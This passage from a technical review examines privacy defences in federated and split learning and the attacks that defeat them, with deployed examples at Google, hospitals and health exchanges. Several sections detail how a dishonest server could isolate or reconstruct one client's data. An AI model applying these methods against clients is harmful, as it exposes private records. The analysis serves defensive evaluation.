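| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Pruning (keeps the largest tenth of the entries) | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| DP-SGD, noise scale 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| DP-SGD, noise scale 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Soteria (masks part of the last layer's gradient) | 89.2% | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| NODE, α = 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |
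| NODE, α = 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Pruning almost defeated the 2020 attack but did little against CI-Net, so a test with older attacks alone would have made it look safe. Soteria did worse on chest X-rays, where CI-Net's reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.96, slightly higher than with no defence. Training with Soteria also took over two and a half hours per pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 84 seconds for undefended training and less than two minutes for DP-SGD and NODE. Ren and Zhang give noise scales for DP-SGD but no values of ε, so the table does not show the effect of a particular privacy budget.

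In DP-SGD, the noise stays the same size while the gradients shrink, so late in training it outweighs them. NODE, the paper's own method, scales the noise to the gradient's length and adds it only at right angles to the gradient. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4), the client might add (−8, 6) and send (−5, 10). The setting α is the cosine of the angle between the true gradient and the one the client sends. At α = 0.1, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient.

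Ren and Zhang state a theorem that NODE has the same differential-privacy budget as DP-SGD with a matching amount of noise. This does not follow from their proof, which only matches the sizes of the two noises. The length of a NODE message is always the true gradient's length divided by α, so two datasets whose gradients differ in length can never produce the same message. This violates the definition of differential privacy for any finite ε unless δ is 1.

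A server that knows α can use this to check guesses. In the example, α is 0.447 and the message has length 11.18, so the true gradient has length 5. Because the noise is at right angles to the true gradient, the server would get 25, the square of that length, if it multiplied the message by the true gradient entry by entry and added the products. The guess (3, 4) gives 25. The guess (4, 3) also has length 5 but gives 10, so the server can reject it. Ren and Zhang did not test an attack that uses these checks. Their other proof of safety covers only an attacker who looks for an image whose gradient exactly equals the altered one. NODE has withstood the attacks tried, but unlike DP-SGD it has no general guarantee.

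### Secure aggregation and the attacks that remain

Secure aggregation does not reduce accuracy, except through rounding, because the clients' masks cancel in the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues report that it increases traffic to 1.73 times the unprotected amount for about a thousand clients, each sending about a million 16-bit numbers. The protocol has a cryptographic proof that the server learns only the sum, but the proof does not limit what the sum reveals.

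If the sum covers few records, whole-batch attacks such as SPEAR++ still apply, regardless of how many clients supplied the records. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack on sentences also works on averaged updates.

A dishonest server can also arrange for the sum to contain mostly one client's data. LOKI does this by giving each client different filters. More simply, the server could send every client but one a network whose first-layer units never fire. Those clients' first-layer gradients would be zero, so the sum would equal the remaining client's gradient. Clients can prevent this by checking that they all received the same parameters, but they cannot as easily rule out that the server operator controls most of the other clients and can subtract their updates.

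Combining noise with secure aggregation lets each client add much less noise than it would need alone. If 100 clients each add noise with a tenth of the required standard deviation, the noise in the sum has the full standard deviation, because variances add. The privacy guarantee weakens if some clients leave out their noise.

### Withholding layers and trusted hardware

Clients could also leave some layers' parameters out of their updates. Withholding the last layers does not stop the closed-form attacks, which use the first layer's gradient. DAGER recovers text from the gradients of the first two attention layers, so clients training GPT-2 could withhold the other ten of its twelve layers and still reveal their sentences.

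Withholding the first layers stops those attacks, but the server can still compute activations from the gradient of a later fully connected layer and try to invert them. If clients never share their first layers, as in the split-learning variant by Pham and colleagues, the server has to attempt the inversion without those layers' weights.

A trusted execution environment isolates part of a processor so that the machine's owner cannot read its contents, and it lets outsiders verify which program it is running. A server could average updates inside one and release only the average, with much the same benefits and limits as secure aggregation. The server could also run the first layers of a network inside one, on records that clients send encrypted.

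Sealed memory is often too small or slow for a whole network, so a designer might seal only the layers closest to the data. The operator could then read the activations once they left the sealed area for ordinary hardware. This would put the operator in the same position as a split-learning server without the client's weights, where FORA and SDAR succeed at many cuts. Sealing a few layers protects the weights and the stored records, but it does not make the activations harder to invert. The protection also depends on the manufacturer and on whether an operator can infer secrets from timing or memory use.

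### NoPeek's penalty

At the cut, the best-known defence is a penalty that *NoPeek* (2020) adds to the training loss. The network minimises

α₁ · DCOR(*x*, *z*) + α₂ · TASK

where TASK is the ordinary loss, DCOR is the distance correlation between the inputs *x* and the activations *z*, and α₁ and α₂ set the balance. To compute the distance correlation, the client measures the distance between every pair of inputs in a batch and between the matching pairs of activations, then checks how closely the two sets of distances agree. If three inputs are 1, 2 and 4 and their activations are 10, 20 and 40, the distances are 1, 2 and 3 for the inputs and 10, 20 and 30 for the activations, so the distance correlation is 1, the maximum. In a network for classifying heartbeats, *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models for Privacy Preserving Training?* (2020) reports values as high as 0.89 after two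 layers.

Distance correlation also falls in deeper layers of an ordinary network, but the penalty makes it fall much faster, and in the NoPeek experiments accuracy dropped by relatively little. A low distance correlation shows that similar inputs no longer have similar activations, but the activations may still be easy to invert. For example, if the client part gave every image its own scrambled code, distance correlation would be low, but an attacker who had the code could recover every image.

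The penalty also depends on an honest server. The client computes the penalty, but the gradient of the task loss comes from the server. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a hijacking server can replace the task with any objective, even if the client keeps the labels, and that this objective cancels the effect of the penalty. For example, the server can design an encoder whose activations have a low distance correlation with the images but can still be inverted by the server's decoder, and then train the client's part of the network to imitate that encoder. The server could also outweigh the penalty by returning larger gradients.

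### Noise on activations

The Fisher-information bounds described earlier give a minimum reconstruction error for noisy activations, but the noise greatly reduces accuracy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking*, measured this reduction in SplitFed on CIFAR-100. They set ε to 5 for the updates of the client part and varied it for the activations. Images remained recognisable until ε for the activations fell to 0.1, and accuracy then dropped from 51% to 39%.

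Wang and colleagues used a method called PixelDP, whose guarantee covers small changes to an image but not the replacement of one image by another, so that budget does not mean what it would for an update. If the guarantee had covered replacement at that budget, including when clients used the trained network, accuracy on 100 equally common classes could not have exceeded about 1.1%.

Okada and Nishio (2026), in *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*, seem to avoid most of the accuracy loss caused by added noise. They added noise to the activations of a trained ResNet-18 whose weights the client could not change. As the noise rose from zero to a standard deviation of 1.5, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 89% to 35%. They then had the client pass its activations through a small trainable network, called an adapter, before adding the noise. This kept accuracy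 at about 88% with a standard deviation of 1.0 and above 84% at 1.5. The SSIM of an attacker's reconstructions fell below 0.1 at a standard deviation of 0.5, with or without the adapter.

Okada and Nishio trained their attacker's decoder on activations without noise and without the adapter, so the test shows only that this decoder fails on altered activations. The method does not prevent the adapter from enlarging the activations, which would make the same noise matter less to the server's layers and to an attacker. If the adapter made the activations ten times as large, the minimum error in the Fisher-information bound for unbiased attackers would be a hundred times smaller. An attacker could adapt by training a substitute for the client's layers and a decoder on the noisy activations the client sends, as FORA does with ordinary activations. Okada and Nishio say that they did not aim to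 provide guarantees and that the privacy comes from the noise, not the adapter.

### LightSplit's projection

*LightSplit*, from May 2026, reduces how much the client sends. Before training, the server draws a random matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 and gives it to all the clients. Each client multiplies its activations by this matrix, which reduces 4,096 numbers to 512, 256 or 128. The server maps the result back to the original size, using either the same matrix or a small trained network, and continues as usual.

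In the small network, the projection might replace the activations (0.5, 0.3) with the single number 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.54. The activations (0.9, 0) also give 0.54, so the server cannot tell the two pairs apart. The server can still classify activations because random projections roughly preserve the distances between them. A further penalty, which the client computes from its own labels, pulls the activations of each class together so that they describe the class more than the individual image.

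The table shows how well SDAR reconstructed CIFAR-10 images when the client sent an eighth as many numbers. "Trained compression" is a rival method that learns to shrink the activations.

| What the client sends | Mean squared error | Typical pixel error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.0076 | 9% | 0.83 |
| Trained compression | 0.0185 | 14% | 0.68 |
| LightSplit without the penalty | 0.0163 | 13% | 0.52 |
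| LightSplit, penalty weight 0.01 | 0.0263 | 16% | 0.37 |
| LightSplit, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.0191 | 14% | 0.53 |

LightSplit made the reconstructions clearly worse, but the highest error was still less than half the 0.06 error of a uniform grey image. By squared error, trained compression did slightly better than LightSplit without the penalty.

According to the abstract, the network keeps more than 95% of its accuracy with up to 32 times fewer numbers, but on CIFAR-100, accuracy at that setting fell from 59.5% to between 51% and 53%. The penalty also greatly reduces accuracy unless clients share the same first layers. When each client had its own, a penalty weight of 0.01 cut CIFAR-10 accuracy by a third with the fixed mapping and by 70% with the trained one. But sharing those layers lets a single colluding client expose the others.

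In the tests against UnSplit, the reconstructions were entirely black, and the scores were identical for every compression ratio, penalty weight and random matrix. The attack had evidently broken down, so its scores do not measure how much information the activations still contained.

The attacks were partly adapted to the protection. The attacker had the matrix, mapped the messages back to full size, and in SDAR's case trained its networks on the protected activations. But none of the tests used an attack designed for projections. *LightSplit* cites a proof that an attacker with a good generator can recover a signal from far fewer measurements than it has values. Over 100 training passes, even the smallest messages add up to 12,800 numbers per image, four times the number of pixel values.

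The LightSplit paper acknowledges that the method has no formal guarantee. The noise-free bound by Hwang and colleagues may not apply either, because the projection ignores fixed directions in the activations, and the client's nonlinear layers can turn these into different directions for different images.

### InfoDecom's three steps

*InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) removes information before adding noise, so that less noise is needed. The client divides each picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 frequencies, as JPEG compression does. It discards the strongest frequencies, which are mostly low ones that carry the broad shapes and shades people recognise. Training then makes the activations of different images more similar while keeping them useful for classification. Finally, the client adds noise scaled to a target value of the paper's leakage measure.

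The test used a ResNet-18 cut after its first convolution, where protection is hardest. The attacker had a copy of the client's part of the network, similar data and a type of decoder from 2019. The table shows how discarding more frequencies affected the results on CIFAR-10.

| Frequencies kept, of 64 | Accuracy | Typical pixel error of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 73% | 15% |
| 41 | 69% | 19% |
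| 32 | 36% | 24% |
| 18 | 10% | 25% |

A uniform grey guess has a typical error of about 25%. The attacker therefore learned almost nothing in the last row, but the classifier's accuracy was no better than chance among ten classes. Deng and colleagues found a better balance between accuracy and reconstruction error than with NoPeek or three noise-based defences, including one that uses the Fisher-information bound. Preparing each face image took 6.6 milliseconds instead of 0.26.

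The noise is the only step with a claimed guarantee, yet removing it hardly changed the result. With 54 frequencies, the attacker's mean squared error fell by 2%. The guarantee can also fail to protect an image, because the formula for the noise multiplies together the activations' sensitivity in every direction and gives zero if the client part ignores even one. By this formula, a client part that dropped a single pixel and sent all the others unchanged would need no noise. Deng and colleagues use an approximation that can avoid a zero in practice, but the example shows that an image can be unsafe even when the measure has a good value.

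### Random masks in split federated learning

Wang and colleagues proposed masking instead of noise. The client's weights keep their random or pretrained initial values, and training adjusts only the probability of using each one. For every batch, the client draws a random mask that switches some weights off. The first unit of the small network has weights 0.5 and 0.25. The patient's measurements would give 0.5 with both weights on, 0.3 with only the first and 0.2 with only the second. At the end of a round, the client sends the fed server a randomly drawn mask, which takes one bit per weight.

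On CIFAR-100, this reached 51.0% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for unprotected SplitFed and 38.9% with noise at ε = 0.1. Attackers' reconstructions were about as poor as with that noise. The full system also keeps some mask entries on the client and out of the shared average, a form of partial parameter sharing. This helped when clients had different data: on handwriting from 190 people, accuracy was 82% with the full system and 68% with masks that every client shared.

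The attack was the same one Wang and colleagues used on unprotected SplitFed. It adjusts dummy inputs to match gradients and activations. An attacker who adapted to the defense could also search for the mask, which would be somewhat easier because all the images in a batch pass through the same one. Each image also passes through about 500 different masks during training, so an attacker who could link the messages from the same image might average out much of the randomness.

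The proofs add little. One gives a minimum reconstruction error that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. The paper describes this matrix as singular, which means it has an eigenvalue of zero, so the minimum error would be zero. Another proof shows that masking strengthens differential privacy, but only if the client has already added noise to the activations, a step the method was meant to avoid. The gain is also negligible. With 100 masked weights, each used with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, an ε of 5 would fall by less than 10⁻³⁹.

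### Encryption at the cut

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so it could hide the activations completely. In *Split Without a Leak*, Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023) used it to train a U-shaped network to classify heartbeats. For one pass over the data, encryption increased the time from 8.6 to 8,100 seconds and the traffic from 0.03 to 240 gigabytes. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 83.5%. To keep the computation feasible, the server ran only one linear layer, so the client gained almost nothing from handing over part of the network.

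Encryption failed to protect the activations in an earlier protocol because the client sent the server two gradients unencrypted, one for the server's outputs and one for its weights. The second gradient is the first multiplied by the activations, so the server could solve for the activations. Nguyen and colleagues showed that the recovered activations closely resembled the original heartbeats. In their corrected version, the client sends only the gradient for the outputs, and the server computes the gradient for the weights in encrypted form.

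The steps they describe appear to leave the same gap open. After each update, the client decrypts the server's new weights and returns them to keep encryption errors from building up. The server can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the weight gradient, and it already has the other gradient. With batches of four, which gave the best accuracy, the two gradients should again be enough to solve for the activations, at least approximately. The signs in the unencrypted gradient also reveal the diagnosis.

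## Deployed systems and systematic reviews

Companies have used federated learning on phones for years. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) cites production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Google has used its system to train features of Gboard, its Android keyboard, such as next-word prediction. But in September 2026, Google described a new version in which phones no longer send updates.

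### Why Google stopped collecting updates

In Google's older system, each phone computed a gradient and uploaded it to a server. The server could read the uploads, so Google used secure aggregation and noise to limit what they revealed. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, explain that phone owners could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their own phones but could not check what the server ran. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, note that basic federated systems need not use differential privacy and give little protection against a malicious provider.

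The older system also got no contribution from most available phones. During the 38 days it took to train a Japanese language model, 35.5 million phones were available, meaning plugged in, on Wi-Fi and sufficiently charged, but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but were interrupted before finishing.

The new system moves the training into trusted execution environments, the sealed parts of a processor described in the previous section:

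1. The phone gets an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in sealed hardware. It checks that a public log lists both the service's software and the programs allowed to process its data.
2. It encrypts its training examples and uploads them.
3. The key service gives the decryption key only to sealed hardware running one of the listed programs.
4. That program trains the model and releases only results with noise added.

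The operator sees the released models and which uploads went into each round, but not what the uploads contain. Outside experts can read the program in the log and check that it adds enough noise. The key service also tracks which results a program has released, because otherwise the operator could rerun a round several times and average out the noise.

An operator therefore has no updates to invert, but a breach of the hardware would be more serious than before. An attacker who defeated the sealed hardware could read the text directly, whereas one who broke into the old server would have had to reconstruct it from gradients. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known weaknesses, and that the key service enforces the expiry date of the decryption keys only on a "best-effort" basis.

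The privacy guarantee is zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which expresses the privacy budget as a single number, with lower numbers meaning more privacy. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, an English model with a budget of 0.215 did about as well on typing speed and corrections as the production model, whose budget was 0.641. By a standard conversion, with δ at one in ten billion, the two budgets correspond to ε values of about 4.7 and 8.3.

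Much of the improvement came from better scheduling. The calculated privacy loss is higher if a phone takes part often or in rounds close together. In the old system, one phone could contribute to up to eight of 5,000 rounds, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. Because the new system collected all the uploads in advance, it could limit each phone to three rounds, at least 1,822 apart.

The new design also removes one of the main reasons for splitting a network, since phones no longer have to train any layers. But Google has so far used it only for models of up to 10 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of the smallest GPT-2.

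### Hospitals, banks and factories

*The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) describes federated projects in several industries. Twenty hospital sites trained a model to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need, drug companies trained models for drug discovery, and Bosch used federated learning to predict machine failures. For finance, the paper mostly discusses possible uses, such as detecting money laundering across banks. Daly and colleagues mention a fraud-detection system trained on data from several banks.

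These projects involve far fewer clients than Google's. Zhao and colleagues put a typical round at five to ten institutions, compared with hundreds or thousands of phones, so secure aggregation combines each client's update with fewer others. If five hospitals each sent the gradient of one batch of 16 records, the sum would cover 80 records. SPEAR++ has recovered some batches larger than that from a network with a fully connected first layer. Adding noise or taking several local steps would make the attack harder, but summing the gradients might not be enough by itself to protect the records.

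Zhao and colleagues consider homomorphic encryption more practical for small groups of institutions than for phones. How much computation it adds depends on how the institutions' data are divided. *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports a test with simulated hospitals. Encryption added about 30% to the computation when each hospital had different patients, and about 450% when the hospitals had different information on the same patients.

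Split learning has had at least one trial with real medical records. In *An Innovative Program to Expand the Use of HIE Data*, ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, announced a pilot in health information exchanges, which pass patient records between healthcare providers. Together, such exchanges receive data from more than 60% of US hospitals, according to ONC's *Project Background*. *Breaking Barriers, Not Privacy* (Elineni, Muir and colleagues, 2025) reports that three exchanges trained a shared model.

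The slides for the talk by Muir, Carlson and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses five conditions from test results, earlier diagnoses and de-identified clinical notes. They trained it in batches of 32 and sent about 2 kilobytes per batch. If that covers the activations for all 32 records, at four bytes per number, each record produced only about 16 numbers. The notes alone entered the network as 768 numbers per record, so the client part must have discarded a lot of information. Sixteen numbers could still reveal several yes-or-no facts, such as whether a patient has diabetes.

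The project assumed an honest-but-curious server and used NoPeek's penalty, which does not guarantee that activations are hard to invert. Contracts barred the central research team from seeing patient data. The slides list testing against attacks as future work, so the project ran real records through the system before testing how well an attacker could recover them.

### An audit that found the decoys

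A system can also pass a privacy test because the test leaves out some of what the server receives. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, found this in a U-shaped system for training the language model Qwen3-0.6B. In the main version, the client ran the first 14 layers and the last few, and the server ran the 11 in between.

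The client sent activations in frames of 80 rows, 32 from the training text and 48 decoys. It also compressed each row to 64 numbers, scrambled the rows differently for every request and added noise. The original privacy test covered only attacks on these activations, and the system passed.

But the server also received a gradient from the client for every row. The client left the decoys out of its loss, so their gradients were exactly zero. If three rows had gradients of (0.3, −0.1), (0, 0) and (−0.2, 0.4), for example, the server could tell that the second was a decoy. Politis and Pappas trained the system nine times, checked 4,096 frames each time, and identified every decoy from its zero gradient.

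This exposed very little text. An attack on the frames' contents correctly identified only 0.65 to 1.50 more tokens per hundred than always guessing the most common token, which is right about 5% to 6% of the time. The main version also reduced the model's quality too much for it to be useful, so Politis and Pappas repeated the test on a version that gave the server only four layers and passed the quality check. The table shows three runs with the original gradients and three in which the client clipped each row's gradient and added noise. A version failed the privacy test if an upper estimate of the attacker's advantage over guessing was more than one percentage point.

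| Test | Original gradients | Clipped gradients with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the zeros identified the decoys | 1,024 of 1,024 | 0 of 1,024 |
| Attacker's advantage, activations only | 0.41 to 0.57 points | 0.41 to 0.42 points |
| Attacker's advantage, activations and gradients | 1.77 to 2.18 points | 0.48 points |

The fix works because the noise gives decoys non-zero gradients too, while clipping keeps the real gradients from standing out by their size. The fix hardly affected the model's quality. Politis and Pappas did not test attacks that combine messages from many training steps, which a real server could attempt.

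In an October 2026 paper, Politis and Pappas call the system they audited "deployed". But they used public Wikipedia text and describe no users, so the audit is better evidence of how a privacy test can fail than of what happens in a live service.

In November, Politis and Pappas (2026) re-examined this audit and other studies from the same research programme in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*. They report that one study had compared each activation with the next token instead of its own, so it could not show whether the client's input was safe. In another study, only four of 24 attack tools had passed a check that they could detect a known leak, but those four still found leaks in 13 of 19 configurations.

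They also found a case where splitting the model had no benefit. In all six comparisons, a client that trained alone got a better model than one that trained with the server and exposed its activations to it.

### What a lack of reported attacks can show

Zhao and colleagues cover both attacks and industrial uses, and they describe no reconstruction attack on a live system outside research. They were not looking for incidents, though, so their review does not rule out such attacks.

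Even a thorough search that found no attacks would be weak evidence that none had occurred, because victims would rarely notice one. An honest-but-curious operator already has the clients' messages and can analyse them in private, even years later. A dishonest server may leave traces in the model or the gradients, but only a client that checks will find them. The operator has little reason to report itself in either case.

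Outsiders may also have easier targets. A criminal who broke into a hospital's network would probably copy the patient records instead of reconstructing them from gradients. A lack of reported attacks could therefore mean that attackers prefer other methods, and the messages may still be easy to invert. Laboratory results show what an attacker could recover under certain conditions, but not how often anyone tries.

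### How the reviews chose their studies

Shabbir and colleagues searched Google Scholar, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, arXiv and SpringerLink for work on split learning, then followed citations in both directions. They excluded papers on distributed learning that did not explicitly mention split learning. They classify attacks and defences by method, required conditions and effectiveness. The version of their review published in the proceedings of a cryptography conference is dated 2027, but the timeline in the 2025 version covers only work from 2021 to 2025.

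Khan and Michalas define their scope by comparing their review with 11 earlier surveys, most of which focused on federated learning or the efficiency of split learning. They organise attacks by who carries them out, what leaks, and when and where it leaks. Much of their review concerns poisoning and hidden triggers, which damage the model without revealing anyone's data.

Zhao and colleagues review federated learning but do not describe how they searched the literature. They conclude that gradient matching works best on small batches, and that attacks which alter the model recover more but are easier to detect. They recommend combining secure aggregation with differential privacy, but warn that even this may fail if an attacker controls most of the clients.

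They also point out that secure aggregation protects only one round at a time. A server might learn the sum of two clients' updates in one round and the sum of the same two plus a third in the next. If the first two clients send the same updates both times, subtracting the first sum from the second reveals the third client's update. A dishonest server can encourage this by sending out the same model in every round. With an honest server, the updates change as the model trains, which makes the attack harder.

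### Where the reviews disagree

Khan and Michalas write that split learning "inherently offers better privacy guarantees" because the client and server do not have each other's layers. Shabbir and colleagues regard exposed gradients and activations as a weakness of collaborative training in general, and recommend split learning mainly for clients with sensitive data and too little computing power to train a large model. The experiments fit Shabbir and colleagues' view better, because the FORA and SDAR attacks reconstructed images without the client's layers, and two studies cited by Khan and Michalas found private information in activations.

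The reviews also differ on what an attacker needs in federated learning. Shabbir and colleagues write that gradients can reveal the inputs even to someone who does not know the model's architecture. Zhao and colleagues list access to the model and to individual updates as requirements for gradient matching. Gradient matching does require the model, but a federated server always has it. Access to individual updates is less certain, because many systems use secure aggregation.

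Zhao and colleagues also doubt that gradient matching works after several local steps, noting that one of the best-known attacks had handled only up to eight images in that setting. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from experiments in the same year. The 2026 attack by Ghosh and Bhattacharya reconstructed small images after 100 local steps, which makes this position harder to defend. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) argues instead that the large number of search steps limits such attacks in some production systems. This would matter to an attacker who needed results during training, but a server can store an update and attack it afterwards.

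Zhao and colleagues consider it an open problem how a phone with little computing power could examine the model it receives from a server that may be dishonest. Wang and Li thought detection was practical, but they timed their detector on a powerful desktop computer. Operators of real systems have also made different assumptions about the server. Google designed its new system so that nobody has to trust its operator, while the health information exchanges assumed that their server would follow the protocol.
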